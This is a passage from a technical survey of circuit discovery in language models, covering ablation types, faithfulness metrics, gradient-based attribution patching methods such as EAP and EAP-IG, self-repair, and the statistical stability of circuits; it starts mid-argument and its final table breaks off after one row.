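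An edge runs from the input to the attention head in the second layer. The program uses only one kind of information from this edge, the position of each character, which is the same for every input. To see what an ablation does to such information, write an activation as a(x) = c + v(x), where c is the same for all prompts and v(x) varies but averages to zero:

| Ablation | New activation | Effect |
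|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Removes both parts |
| Mean | c | Removes the varying part |
| Resample | c + v(x′) | Takes the varying part from another prompt x′ |

The positional information belongs to c. Zero ablation deletes this information and breaks the program, so the edge must be in the circuit. The edge can be left out under resample ablation, which changes nothing because it replaces the information with an identical copy.

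Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC and two other methods on this transformer. All three methods used or approximated resample ablation, but the reference circuit included the positional edge, so the methods appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues later removed the edge from the reference circuit and adapted the two other methods to score edges rather than nodes. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly. Conmy and colleagues had also found that, with zero ablation, ACDC perfectly recovers the larger circuit that includes the edge.

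Both circuits are therefore correct, but for different tasks. One task includes working out where each character is, while in the other that information is already given. Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit depends on the ablation as well as the prompts, because the ablation partly defines the task.

### Choosing the ablation to fit the question

If the choice of ablation helps define the question being tested, researchers can decide on the question first and then choose the ablation. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation for an IOI circuit that should include the mechanism for deciding that a name comes next. Mean ablation suits a circuit that only needs to choose between the names. Researchers should test a circuit specified by edges or token positions at the same level of detail.

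Zhang and Nanda had already given similar advice for activation patching. They compared two ways of corrupting a prompt: adding random noise, as the 2022 study of factual recall had done, and replacing a name or other key word with a similar one. In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak from word replacement. They suspect that noise disrupts the model by creating inputs unlike any in its training, the same problem that deleting pixels caused in image benchmarks.

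The IOI circuit provides some evidence for this. Normally the name movers give 0.58 of their attention to the indirect object. After word replacement the pattern is the same with the names reversed, but after noise they split their attention almost evenly between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the clean values of the S-inhibition heads recovers the whole logit difference after word replacement but only 49% after noise. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend word replacement whenever a suitable substitute exists.

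They also prefer the logit difference to the probability of the right answer. A head that raises the logits of all names equally does not change the logit difference, so it will not be mistaken for part of the mechanism that chooses between them. Probability can also hide negative heads, because if corruption has already reduced the right answer's probability to 0.03, patching such a head can lower it by at most another 0.03.

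Even a natural-looking replacement has to suit the research question. Using activation patching, Zhang and Nanda found only one of the three name movers when they replaced the second John. When they changed the first John and Mary instead, they found all three with almost every variant of the method. The two replacements are useful for tracing different information through the model, and Zhang and Nanda suggest trying both.

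This approach fully resolves the Tracr case and explains why zero, mean and resample ablation can justifiably give different scores. It does not explain away the IOI circuit's overshoot in the test that best fits the circuit's specification, or its poor match on many individual prompts. Both results are evidence against the circuit as an account of how GPT-2 small does the task.

### Scoring practice in 2025 and 2026

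Researchers now usually place the score on a scale between an empty circuit and the full model:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the chosen measure of performance and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, observes that researchers often define faithfulness ad hoc, and proposes two scores that cover many circuit sizes. If f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit with a fraction k of the edges, then

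CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR stands for *integrated circuit performance ratio* and CMD for *integrated circuit-model distance*. A method whose circuits recover 100% at every size has a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. If they recover 130% at every size, CPR improves to 1.3 but CMD worsens to 0.3. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CPR for finding the parts that make a model perform well and CMD for explaining its whole algorithm. However, *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that CMD can penalise a method for correctly finding components with negative effects, because including them early lowers faithfulness at small circuit sizes.

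For individual circuits, many researchers follow ACDC in using KL divergence. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) computes 1 − KL ÷ KL_cut, where KL_cut is the divergence with every edge cut. It also checks that ablating the circuit destroys the behaviour and that a random circuit of the same size fails. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random edge sets of equal size, and every circuit beat all 100. This test is easy to pass, since random circuits scored 0.00 every time in Khadka's tests on seven new tasks.

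Some of this work also changes the meaning of "completeness". *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls a circuit complete if ablating it does as much damage as ablating the whole model. That requires a single test, whereas Wang and colleagues' criterion covers every subset of the circuit. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) reports a similar measure, called *kill*, alongside faithfulness, because a circuit can support a behaviour without the intact model depending on it.

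Mean and resample ablation are now more common than zero ablation, which *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) uses only as a robustness check because zero-ablation scores vary more. Papers still differ in which components they leave intact and how they score the circuit. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) leaves all heads intact at a few essential tokens and scores the circuit by whether the right objects are among the most likely outputs. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) scores a circuit of MLP neurons while leaving every attention head and all MLP neurons in the first 16 layers intact, but it assigns a score of zero to a model with all heads and MLP neurons ablated. An empty circuit could therefore score above zero, and part of any circuit's score may come from components outside it.

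*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tested whether faithfulness scores rank circuits correctly. It compared pairs of circuits that had the same size and came from the same search method, and measured how well each performed the task on new prompts. KL divergence under resample ablation gave a better score to the worse circuit in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method (20.6% for ACDC). In those pairs, choosing by faithfulness score would mean rejecting a better circuit that the search had already found.

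## Gradient approximations in circuit discovery

Because every ablation needs its own run of the model, testing the roughly 32,000 edges of GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompt pairs would take about 32 million runs. Testing smaller components would take even more. For a single prompt of 1,024 tokens, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations that one could patch in Chinchilla 70B, a large language model. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects from gradients, using much the same formula that ImageNet-era methods applied to pixels. In this section, a circuit is again faithful if its outputs match the model's. Faithfulness is separate from how accurately gradients predict the effects of patching, and improving one does not guarantee an improvement in the other.

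### Edge attribution patching

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, developed *edge attribution patching* (EAP) from an earlier proposal by Neel Nanda. Suppose an edge carries the output of node u to node v. Let z_u be that output on the clean prompt and z′_u its value on the corrupted prompt. The input to v is the sum of what its incoming edges carry, so patching this one edge shifts the input by z′_u − z_u. If L is the measure of performance, a first-order Taylor approximation gives

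L(edge patched) − L(clean) ≈ (z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L

where ∇_v L is the gradient of L with respect to the input of v, taken on the clean prompt. The procedure is short:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and save every node's output.
2. Run the clean prompt and save the outputs again.
3. Backpropagate once from L, which yields the gradient at every node's input.
4. For each edge, multiply the change at its source by the gradient at its destination.

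Scoring every edge for a prompt pair therefore takes two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the number of edges. Syed and colleagues then keep the edges with the largest absolute scores.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, point out that this is essentially a known method for scoring input features, which multiplies each feature's difference from a baseline by its gradient. Here the corrupted prompt replaces the baseline image. Kramár and colleagues trace similar formulas to 2016 and 2017 work on pruning neural networks.

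EAP cannot use KL divergence from the unpatched model as L, because that divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing has been patched, so its gradient is also zero and every edge scores 0. With other measures, Syed and colleagues found that EAP recovered hand-traced circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. On the docstring task, however, EAP's scores matched the effects of real patching poorly (R² = 0.27), and the fitted line suggested that they were too large by about a factor of two. It is surprising that a poor approximation to patching would outperform a method that actually patches. One possible reason is that agreement with a hand-traced circuit is a poor test of a method.

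### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, but patching can change an activation a great deal, so a gradient estimate of a patch's effect can be far off. Suppose an attention head attends to two tokens, and the first token's score is 6 higher than the second's. The softmax function, which turns scores into attention weights, gives the first token a weight of 0.998. Patching that token's key lowers its score by 8, and the weight drops to 0.12, a change of −0.88. The slope at the starting point is 0.0025, so the gradient estimate of the change is 0.0025 × −8 = −0.02.

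Kramár and colleagues found many *false negatives* (important components with low scores) among the queries and keys of Pythia-12B. Their method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the steps after that. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

AtP\* also addresses cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by a tenth, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, ten times too small. AtP\* blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 10, so the component no longer looks negligible.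 This method takes one backward pass per layer. It helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt pair.

They concentrate on false negatives because false positives are easy to catch. After ranking the components, they actually patch them in descending order, which exposes any that scored too high. To check the components too far down the list to be patched this way, they patch random subsets of them and use the results to put a statistical upper bound on the largest effect they could have missed. The bound assumes that component effects roughly add up, so it is least reliable where components interact.

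### Gradients along a path

The capped sum y = min(1, a + b) has the same saturation problem when a and b are edges into one node. If both edges carry 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, the gradient on the clean prompt is 0, so EAP scores both edges 0. Averaging the gradient along the line from the corrupted to the clean values gives ½, as it did for integrated gradients. Multiplying by the change from clean to corrupted, which is −1, gives each edge a score of −½.

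It helps to compare this with a case in which b carries ½ on both prompts:

| Case | Real effect of patching a alone | EAP score of a | Path-averaged score of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| b also changes from 1 to 0 | 0 | 0 | −½ |
| b stays at ½ | −½ | 0 | −½ |

When b stays at ½, the path average exactly recovers a real effect that EAP misses. When both edges change, EAP correctly shows that patching a alone does nothing, while the path average wrongly assigns it an effect. But the path average is more useful for building a circuit, since a circuit that leaves out both edges outputs 0. The path average's two scores add up to −1, the effect of patching both edges.

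Hanna and colleagues built this repair into *EAP-IG*, which combines EAP with integrated gradients. It blends the token embeddings of the two prompts, z for the clean and z′ for the corrupted, and averages the gradient over m blends:

score of (u, v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ_k ∇_v L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)), for k = 1, …, m

The experiments use m = 5 steps, which makes EAP-IG about five times as slow as EAP. EAP-IG also works with KL divergence, because the gradient is no longer zero at the blended inputs. A simpler variant that averages only the gradients on the clean and corrupted prompts did almost as well, and EAP-IG clearly beat it on just one task. In the capped sum example, this variant also gives −½, because the gradients 0 and 1 average to ½, which is then multiplied by −1.

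Hanna and colleagues compared circuits found by EAP, EAP-IG and actual patching of single edges on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They scored the circuits by resample ablation, on a scale where 0 is the corrupted model's performance and 1 is the full model's.

| Task | Faithfulness of the circuits |
|---|---|
| Indirect objects | EAP and EAP-IG level off near 0.6; real patching exceeds 0.8 |
| Gender bias in pronouns | EAP and EAP-IG exceed 0.8 but trail real patching in circuits of up to 500 edges |
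| Greater-than | EAP-IG leads EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
| Country of a capital | EAP-IG leads EAP by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Subject–verb agreement | EAP stays at 0 until the circuit has 1,000 edges |
| Category of a word, such as gems for diamonds | At 2,000 edges, EAP-IG with KL divergence is fully faithful and EAP only about halfway |

EAP failed at subject–verb agreement partly because it gave a low score to an edge that is essential for this task, the one from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer. Many heads in its circuits also had no incoming edges, and Hanna and colleagues prune such heads because they receive only corrupted input. This pruning removed the entire circuit at 100 and 200 edges.

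EAP-IG's gains over EAP do not clearly come from more accurate estimates of patching effects, since its errors were not consistently smaller. Its scores correlated better with the real effects, but it ranked the full set of edges less accurately than EAP and agreed better with real patching only on roughly the top 50 edges. The capped sum suggests that the gains may come from moving the whole input along the path, which lets EAP-IG credit edges that matter only in combination and that single-edge patching misses. Hanna and colleagues did not test this explanation, and single-edge patching still found better circuits on the indirect-object task.

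### Overlap with a reference circuit

The same experiments undermine the evidence that first made EAP attractive. For the IOI task, Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-traced circuit. Its faithfulness was 0%, while the corresponding circuit for the greater-than task reached 51%. A list of nodes doesn't show how they connect, and one missing edge can keep a correct set of heads from receiving the information they need.

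Overlap between the circuits for different tasks is also hard to interpret. Across pairs of tasks, node overlap correlated strongly with how well one task's circuit performed the other task (0.86), but much of this correlation came from pairs with very high or very low overlap. The capital and word-category circuits had a node overlap of 0.58 (shared nodes divided by all nodes in either circuit). The word-category circuit was 0.61 faithful on the capital task, but the capital circuit was only 0.2 faithful on the word-category task. Node overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot reflect this difference.

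Circuits can also perform similar functions while sharing few components. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) used attribution patching with integrated gradients on three models that accept both images and text. It compared matched tasks, such as counting objects in a picture and counting words in a list. At the token positions that hold the question, the circuits for the two formats shared only 12% of their components after correction for chance. Swapping these parts of the circuits still had little effect on faithfulness, whereas swapping the parts that process the picture or the list reduced it considerably.

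Overlap with a reference circuit can still matter when faithfulness is high. Hanna and colleagues warn that their best word-category circuit may score well because it omits heads that normally hurt performance. A reference circuit could reveal such an omission if it is complete.

### Approximations from 2025 and 2026

The straight path that EAP-IG uses can still cross flat regions. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, found that the gradient for one IOI edge was near zero over the first and last fifths of that path. Their path adapts to the model, moving at each step in the direction that most quickly brings the output closer to the corrupted one. They report faithfulness gains of up to 17.7% over earlier gradient methods on GPT-2 models.

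*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, another ImageNet-era method, which passes the output back through the layers by special rules. The rules treat attention weights and the scaling factors in normalization layers as constants. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large on 100 IOI prompt pairs, the correlation with real patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. Modified backpropagation has a poor record on images, but here researchers could compare it directly with the effects it was meant to predict. Because RelP holds attention weights constant, it ignores effects that come from changing them, so it may miss components such as S-inhibition heads, which work by changing where the name movers attend.

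The starting point also matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses RelP with the backward pass on the corrupted prompt, which corresponds to restoring clean activations in a corrupted run. For the capped sum, even the ordinary gradient is 1 on the corrupted prompt, so it correctly predicts that restoring either edge alone restores the output.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse the error itself. If δ is the change in a component's activation and H the matrix of second derivatives of the performance measure, then

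error = ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

They add the first term to the estimate, or split the change into several steps and correct each one. In the attention example, a single correction only improves the estimate from −0.02 to −0.10, while five corrected steps give −0.92, close to the true effect of −0.88. The table shows their average error on the five components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects.

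| Model and task | Attribution patching | One corrected step | Five corrected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The single step overshot on Pythia because the activation change was too large. The factual recall errors are harder to explain. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the error was 40.7% with five corrected steps and 40.6% with integrated gradients applied to one head at a time. Both methods should approach the exact patching effect as the steps get smaller. They agree with each other but not with patching, which suggests that something besides curvature is involved.

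Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to nonlinearities later in the network, and argue that local fixes such as AtP\* are therefore incomplete. They found that the curvature of an MLP neuron's activation function was almost uncorrelated with the curvature of the whole network's response. But they did not include AtP\* in their comparison, and its attention fix applies to queries and keys, which feed directly into a softmax.

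The paper proposes correcting only components with a high *reliability score*, the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. In GPT-2, for example, head 4.11 ranked seventh by real patching but 27th by attribution patching, and its reliability score was high. But computing the score already requires the second-order term that the correction adds. By the paper's count, that takes two backward passes per head and prompt, while real patching takes one forward pass. For a short list of suspect heads, real patching seems the better choice.

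### Checking the proposed circuit

Gradient scores, which circuit discovery inherited from saliency maps, only propose a circuit. Researchers can then test it by ablating the rest of the model and checking whether the behaviour survives, which limits the damage from a poor approximation. Hanna and colleagues used this test to discover that EAP's circuits for subject–verb agreement did nothing. Saliency maps often had no such test, and deleting pixels was a poor substitute because it created images unlike the training data. In a language model, the replacement values come from real prompts, although a mixture of clean and corrupted activations may still be unlike those the model normally produces.

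An ablation score is a weaker check on what the gradient missed. As in the capped sum, a circuit can score perfectly while including only one of two redundant parts. Ablating the circuit in the full model can expose the omission, because the omitted part still produces the behaviour.

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) include this kind of test in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*. They studied whether models predict a living agent after "The victim was examined by the" and an inanimate cause after "The victim was blinded by the". They used EAP-IG on 500 prompt pairs for each of four models, rejecting EAP-GP because it is reportedly about five times slower. On other prompts, they looked for the smallest circuit with at least 85% faithfulness. It contained 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and between 7% and 13% in the other models. Random circuits of the same size scored at least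 85 percentage points lower, and ablating the discovered edges showed that they were necessary for the task. But the circuits transferred unevenly to related animacy tasks, so Punzo and colleagues do not claim to have found a general mechanism for animacy.

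## Redundant components and circuits that change with the input

An ablation measures a component's importance by what happens without it. This works best if the rest of the network behaves as before, but in language models later components often compensate for the loss, which researchers call *self-repair*. The measured effect then understates what the component normally does. Circuits have a related problem, because a different sample of prompts can produce a different circuit for the same task. In this section, faithfulness means causal relevance for single components and matching the model's outputs for circuits. The harder question is what we can infer about mechanism when a circuit matches those outputs, or when it fails to match them on new inputs.

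### Self-repair after an ablation

In GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect objects, the backup name movers take over when researchers disable the main ones. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. Their prompts asked for facts, such as which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner professionally plays. They measured each layer's importance for the model's top answer in two ways:

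direct effect = what the layer's own output adds to the answer's logit

total effect = the answer's logit in the normal run − its logit with the layer ablated

They measured the direct effect by passing the layer's output straight to the model's final step, which converts the residual stream into logits. They measured the total effect by replacing the layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also remove information that later layers use. The two measures were also poorly correlated, except in the late layers.

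To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer at a time and measured the direct effects of all the others again. In one example, disabling attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The MLP layers also responded. Late MLP layers normally reduce the logit of the top answer, and many of them reduced it less after the ablation. A made-up example shows how the two responses combine:

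| Contribution to the answer's logit | Normal run | Layer A ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layer A | +2.0 | 0 |
| Later attention layer | +0.5 | +1.3 |
| Later MLP layers | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Total | 1.5 | 0.8 |

The direct effect of layer A is 2.0, but its total effect is only 0.7. Neither number alone measures the layer's importance. The direct effect leaves out the 0.5 that the MLP layers subtract only because A is active. The total effect is lowered by the extra 0.8 that the later attention layer adds only when A is ablated. Path patching, which freezes the other heads but lets the MLP layers respond, would give 1.5.

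Self-repair differs from the redundancy in the capped sum, min(1, a + b), where both inputs are active at once. Suppose instead that y = a + b and that b = max(0, 1 − a). When a = 1, b is 0 and y is 1. Removing a raises b to 1, so y stays at 1. Philosophers call this *preemption*, as when Billy throws his rock only if Suzy misses. In both cases, ablating either input alone has no effect, but with preemption only a contributes to y in the normal run. Researchers can therefore recognise a backup by comparing its direct effect before and after another component is ablated, as McGrath and colleagues did.

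It isn't obvious why this model would have such backups, since it was trained without dropout, which rewards redundancy by randomly disabling parts of a network during training. Part of the explanation may be that some of the compensation needs no dedicated backup. The model's final normalization step divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. If the stream is the sum of two perpendicular vectors with lengths 3 and 4, its length is 5. Removing the first vector leaves a length of 4, so normalization makes the second vector's contribution 25% larger even though nothing has replaced the first. The weaker response of the MLP layers also needs no dedicated backup, because a layer that erases part of a signal has less to erase when the signal is gone. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) identifies both mechanisms as partial causes.

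McGrath and colleagues observed only partial compensation, and they leave open what layer 20 replaces. It might restore only the answer's logit, or also other information that the ablated layer would have supplied to later layers. They suggest ablating several layers together to find out. Similarly, researchers testing whether a behaviour depends on a set of heads should disable the likely backups too.

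### Circuits as statistical estimates

A circuit usually comes from scores averaged over a few hundred prompts or more. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat those prompts as a sample, and the circuit as an estimate that would have come out differently with another sample. If S(e, x, x′) is the effect of patching edge e on clean prompt x with its value from corrupted prompt x′, then the quantity of interest is the edge's average effect over all such pairs:

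μ_e = E[S(e, x, x′)]

Researchers estimate μ_e from the pairs they have, then select edges by a rule such as keeping the highest scores. The resulting circuit therefore depends on the prompts they sampled, how they corrupted them and the selection rule.

Méloux and colleagues first measured how much an edge's effect varies between prompts. They patched every edge of GPT-2 small on every prompt of an indirect-object dataset, without gradient approximations. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean, and it often exceeded the mean when they used EAP's gradient approximation instead.

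Averaging over prompts reduces this variation, so it does not by itself make a circuit unstable. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean, so an edge far above the cut-off will almost always stay in the circuit. Edges near the cut-off are less stable. If two edges have true averages of 1.00 and 1.05, each with that error, the sample will rank them in the wrong order more than a third of the time. A model with tens of thousands of edges can have many such pairs.

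Méloux and colleagues tested whole circuits with the *bootstrap*. They made 100 new datasets by randomly drawing prompts from the original one, allowing repeats, and ran the entire search on each. They also tried paraphrased prompts and new datasets from the same generator. The tasks were indirect object identification, greater-than comparison and subject–verb agreement, and the models were GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They compared circuits by the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The *circuit error* is the share of prompts on which the circuit's top answer differs from the model's.

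| Change to the data | Average circuit error | Average Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.440 | 0.561 |
| New datasets | 0.300 | 0.790 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.150 | 0.799 |

Two 100-edge circuits with a Jaccard index of 0.561 share about 72 edges. The circuits varied more in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small, and instruction tuning made little difference.

The rows of this table are hard to compare. The paraphrasing test left out subject–verb agreement, a task on which the circuits in the instruction-tuned Llama had errors of around 0.75, so the test's low average error may partly reflect easier tasks. Resampling the same prompts also changed the circuits more than drawing new prompts did, which is odd because the bootstrap is meant to imitate new samples. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in the prompts, while individual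 edges fluctuate with sampling noise.

The circuits also depended on the search settings. For the instruction-tuned Llama, Méloux and colleagues compared seven combinations of gradient method, averaging rule and type of ablation. On the greater-than task, six of the seven circuits had almost the same error, 0.19 or 0.20, but their Jaccard indices with the most typical of the seven ranged from 1 down to 0.086, where almost no edges are shared. The indirect-object results are weaker evidence of instability. Overlap there fell to 0.071, but every circuit had an error of at least 0.69, meaning that it disagreed with the model on more than two thirds of prompts and was a poor explanation regardless of overlap.

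Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers run the bootstrap routinely and report the average Jaccard index and the variation in circuit error. They also recommend justifying the settings, repeating the search with other settings, and varying the corruption. In GPT-2 small, for instance, the similarity between circuits was most erratic when the noise added to the token embeddings had an amplitude of about 0.2. The Jaccard index counts every edge equally, so it may not reveal that a circuit has a stable core that performs most of the computation and a periphery that changes with each sample.

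In 2024, Shi and colleagues developed statistical tests for whether a proposed circuit is necessary, sufficient and minimal. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, many published circuits do not pass strict tests of both necessity and sufficiency. The meaning of a pass depends on the hypothesis that the test rejects. For example, beating 100 random circuits of the same size is good evidence that a circuit is better than a random one, but not that it is close to the full model. Méloux and colleagues add that tests of a fixed circuit don't address whether another sample would have led to the same circuit.

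### Components that recur and components that are specific

Averaging over prompts also hides whether individual prompts use the same components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (May 2026) examined this in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks included addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the study scored the model's parts with EAP-IG or RelP and kept the top 10%. It defined the task's circuit S as the parts that appeared in at least half of these per-example circuits C_i, then measured

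reuse = average over examples of |S ∩ C_i| ÷ |C_i|

A high value means that most of what matters for one example also matters for the others. The study also asked whether the circuit belongs to its task in particular. For each task, it ablated the task's own circuit and each of the other five circuits, and measured accuracy on 200 new examples:

specificity gap = drop from ablating the task's own circuit − average drop from ablating another task's circuit

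The parts were either components (attention heads and whole MLP layers) or individual MLP neurons.

| Measure | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of components are therefore consistent across examples but not specific to a task, and circuits of neurons are the reverse. The study tested features from sparse autoencoders only in Gemma-2-2B, where they behaved much like neurons.

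Circuits made of whole components overlap partly because the components are large. Gemma-2-2B has 234 components, 26 of them MLP layers, so the top 10% is about 23 components. The EAP-IG circuits for the two Gemma models consisted almost entirely of MLP layers (93.5% and 98.5%). A 23-component circuit with that many MLP layers has to include most of the model's 26, whatever the task. Two such circuits would overlap heavily even if the tasks used different neurons within each layer. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP layers and three were attention heads. One of those heads attended mostly to the marker at the beginning of the text, which suggests a general-purpose role.

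Component circuits overlap even between tasks as different as addition and science questions, so earlier claims that two tasks share an algorithm need more support than shared components. A 2024 study by Merullo and colleagues, for example, found that 78% of the attention heads in GPT-2 Medium's indirect-object circuit were also used in a task about coloured objects. The two tasks may well have steps in common. Comparing them with unrelated tasks would show how much overlap to expect anyway.

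Each model has at least 229,376 MLP neurons, so a reuse of 3.9% among the top tenth still amounts to roughly 900 neurons or more. Ablating these recurring neurons usually damaged their own task much more than other tasks. The main exception was the indirect-object task, where removing the neuron circuit did not reduce accuracy on that task. A small set of neurons may therefore be important throughout a task while the rest of each example's circuit varies.

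The choice of method changed the circuits more than the choice of task did. The EAP-IG and RelP component circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. Someone comparing circuits found by different methods could easily mistake a difference between methods for a difference between mechanisms.

### Several mechanisms within one task

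If circuits vary between prompts of the same kind, the model may be using several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (May 2026) argues that standard methods would fail to notice. It deliberately mixed two tasks in one dataset, arithmetic and *entity binding*, in which a prompt states which object is in which box and then asks about one box. EAP-IG kept 5% of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The scores run from 0 (empty circuit) to 1 (full model):

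| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture works on both tasks, although neither separate circuit works on the other's task. Of its edges, 28% appear in both separate circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit. It is largely two circuits combined, but its high scores don't show this.

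These poor transfers are consistent with the finding that component circuits are not specific to their tasks, because the two studies measured different things. Ablating a shared MLP layer can damage every task, so circuits can look equally necessary for all of them. But a circuit can still fail to perform another task on its own if it lacks the edges that task needs.

The data-driven study then looked for several mechanisms within a single task. It used 32 variants of four tasks, which differed in complexity, syntax or subject matter but not in the rule that determines the answer. For example, one variant of the indirect-object task names three people instead of two. The study found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants, giving 136 pairs across three models. A transfer failed if the transferred circuit scored below the variant's own circuit by more than the noise in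 the test scores. Transfer succeeded in both directions for 43 pairs, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. All nine pairs of variants that copy a repeated sequence transferred in both directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, a circuit for questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

The study presents the seven double failures as its strongest evidence for separate mechanisms. Four involve indirect objects and three involve entity binding, for which the study cites a 2025 report by Gur-Arieh and colleagues of three interacting mechanisms. The study also grouped prompts by their edge scores, without using the variant labels, and found a circuit for each group. In all seven cases, the two variants ended up in different groups. In four of the seven, the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants, compared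 with two of seven with random splits. This is modest support from a small number of cases. For the other pairs, grouping by edge scores did not consistently reveal more structure than random splits.

### Different circuits with the same function

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026) kept the task fixed and varied how common the words were. Each prompt contained a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words, and then A B C, and the model had to continue with D. The study grouped words into four bands by frequency in the training data and added a control condition that mixed the bands. It ran ACDC, the edge-by-edge search, three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, with new prompts for each run.

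At first the 75 circuits seemed to show that the models process rare and common words differently. In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. Transfer between bands also depended on direction. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common ones, but accuracy in the other direction was only 71.7%. A rule like the data-driven study's would probably classify this as one-way transfer.

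Further results are evidence against separate mechanisms. In Pythia-1.4b, repeated searches within the same word-frequency band found pairs of circuits with an average Jaccard index of 0.385, barely above the 0.366 for pairs from different bands, so most of the variation between circuits had nothing to do with word frequency. The circuits still worked about equally well on one another's test prompts.

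The study also examined the edges that appeared in only one band's circuits. If they carried out a special computation for that band, adding them to the edges shared by all conditions should help that band most. The study therefore calculated

transfer efficiency = average gain in accuracy on other bands ÷ gain on the edges' own band

An efficiency near 100% means the edges help every band equally, and one near 0% means they help only their own. In Pythia-1.4b, the supposedly band-specific edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others, an efficiency of 97%. The smallest model had the lowest efficiency, 81%, and performed poorly even with all its edges intact. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the strictly universal edges lacked.

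Finally, the study tested the models without relying on any circuit. It copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band.

A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests could have detected separate mechanisms. The study therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue at the start of the prompt told the model to copy from the prompt, and another told it to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six of the ten models, ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the table on MLP layers. The same procedure gave very different results for these six:

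| Comparison | Copying with rare or common words | Copying or a memorised table |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index within a condition | 0.385 to 0.795 | 0.789 |
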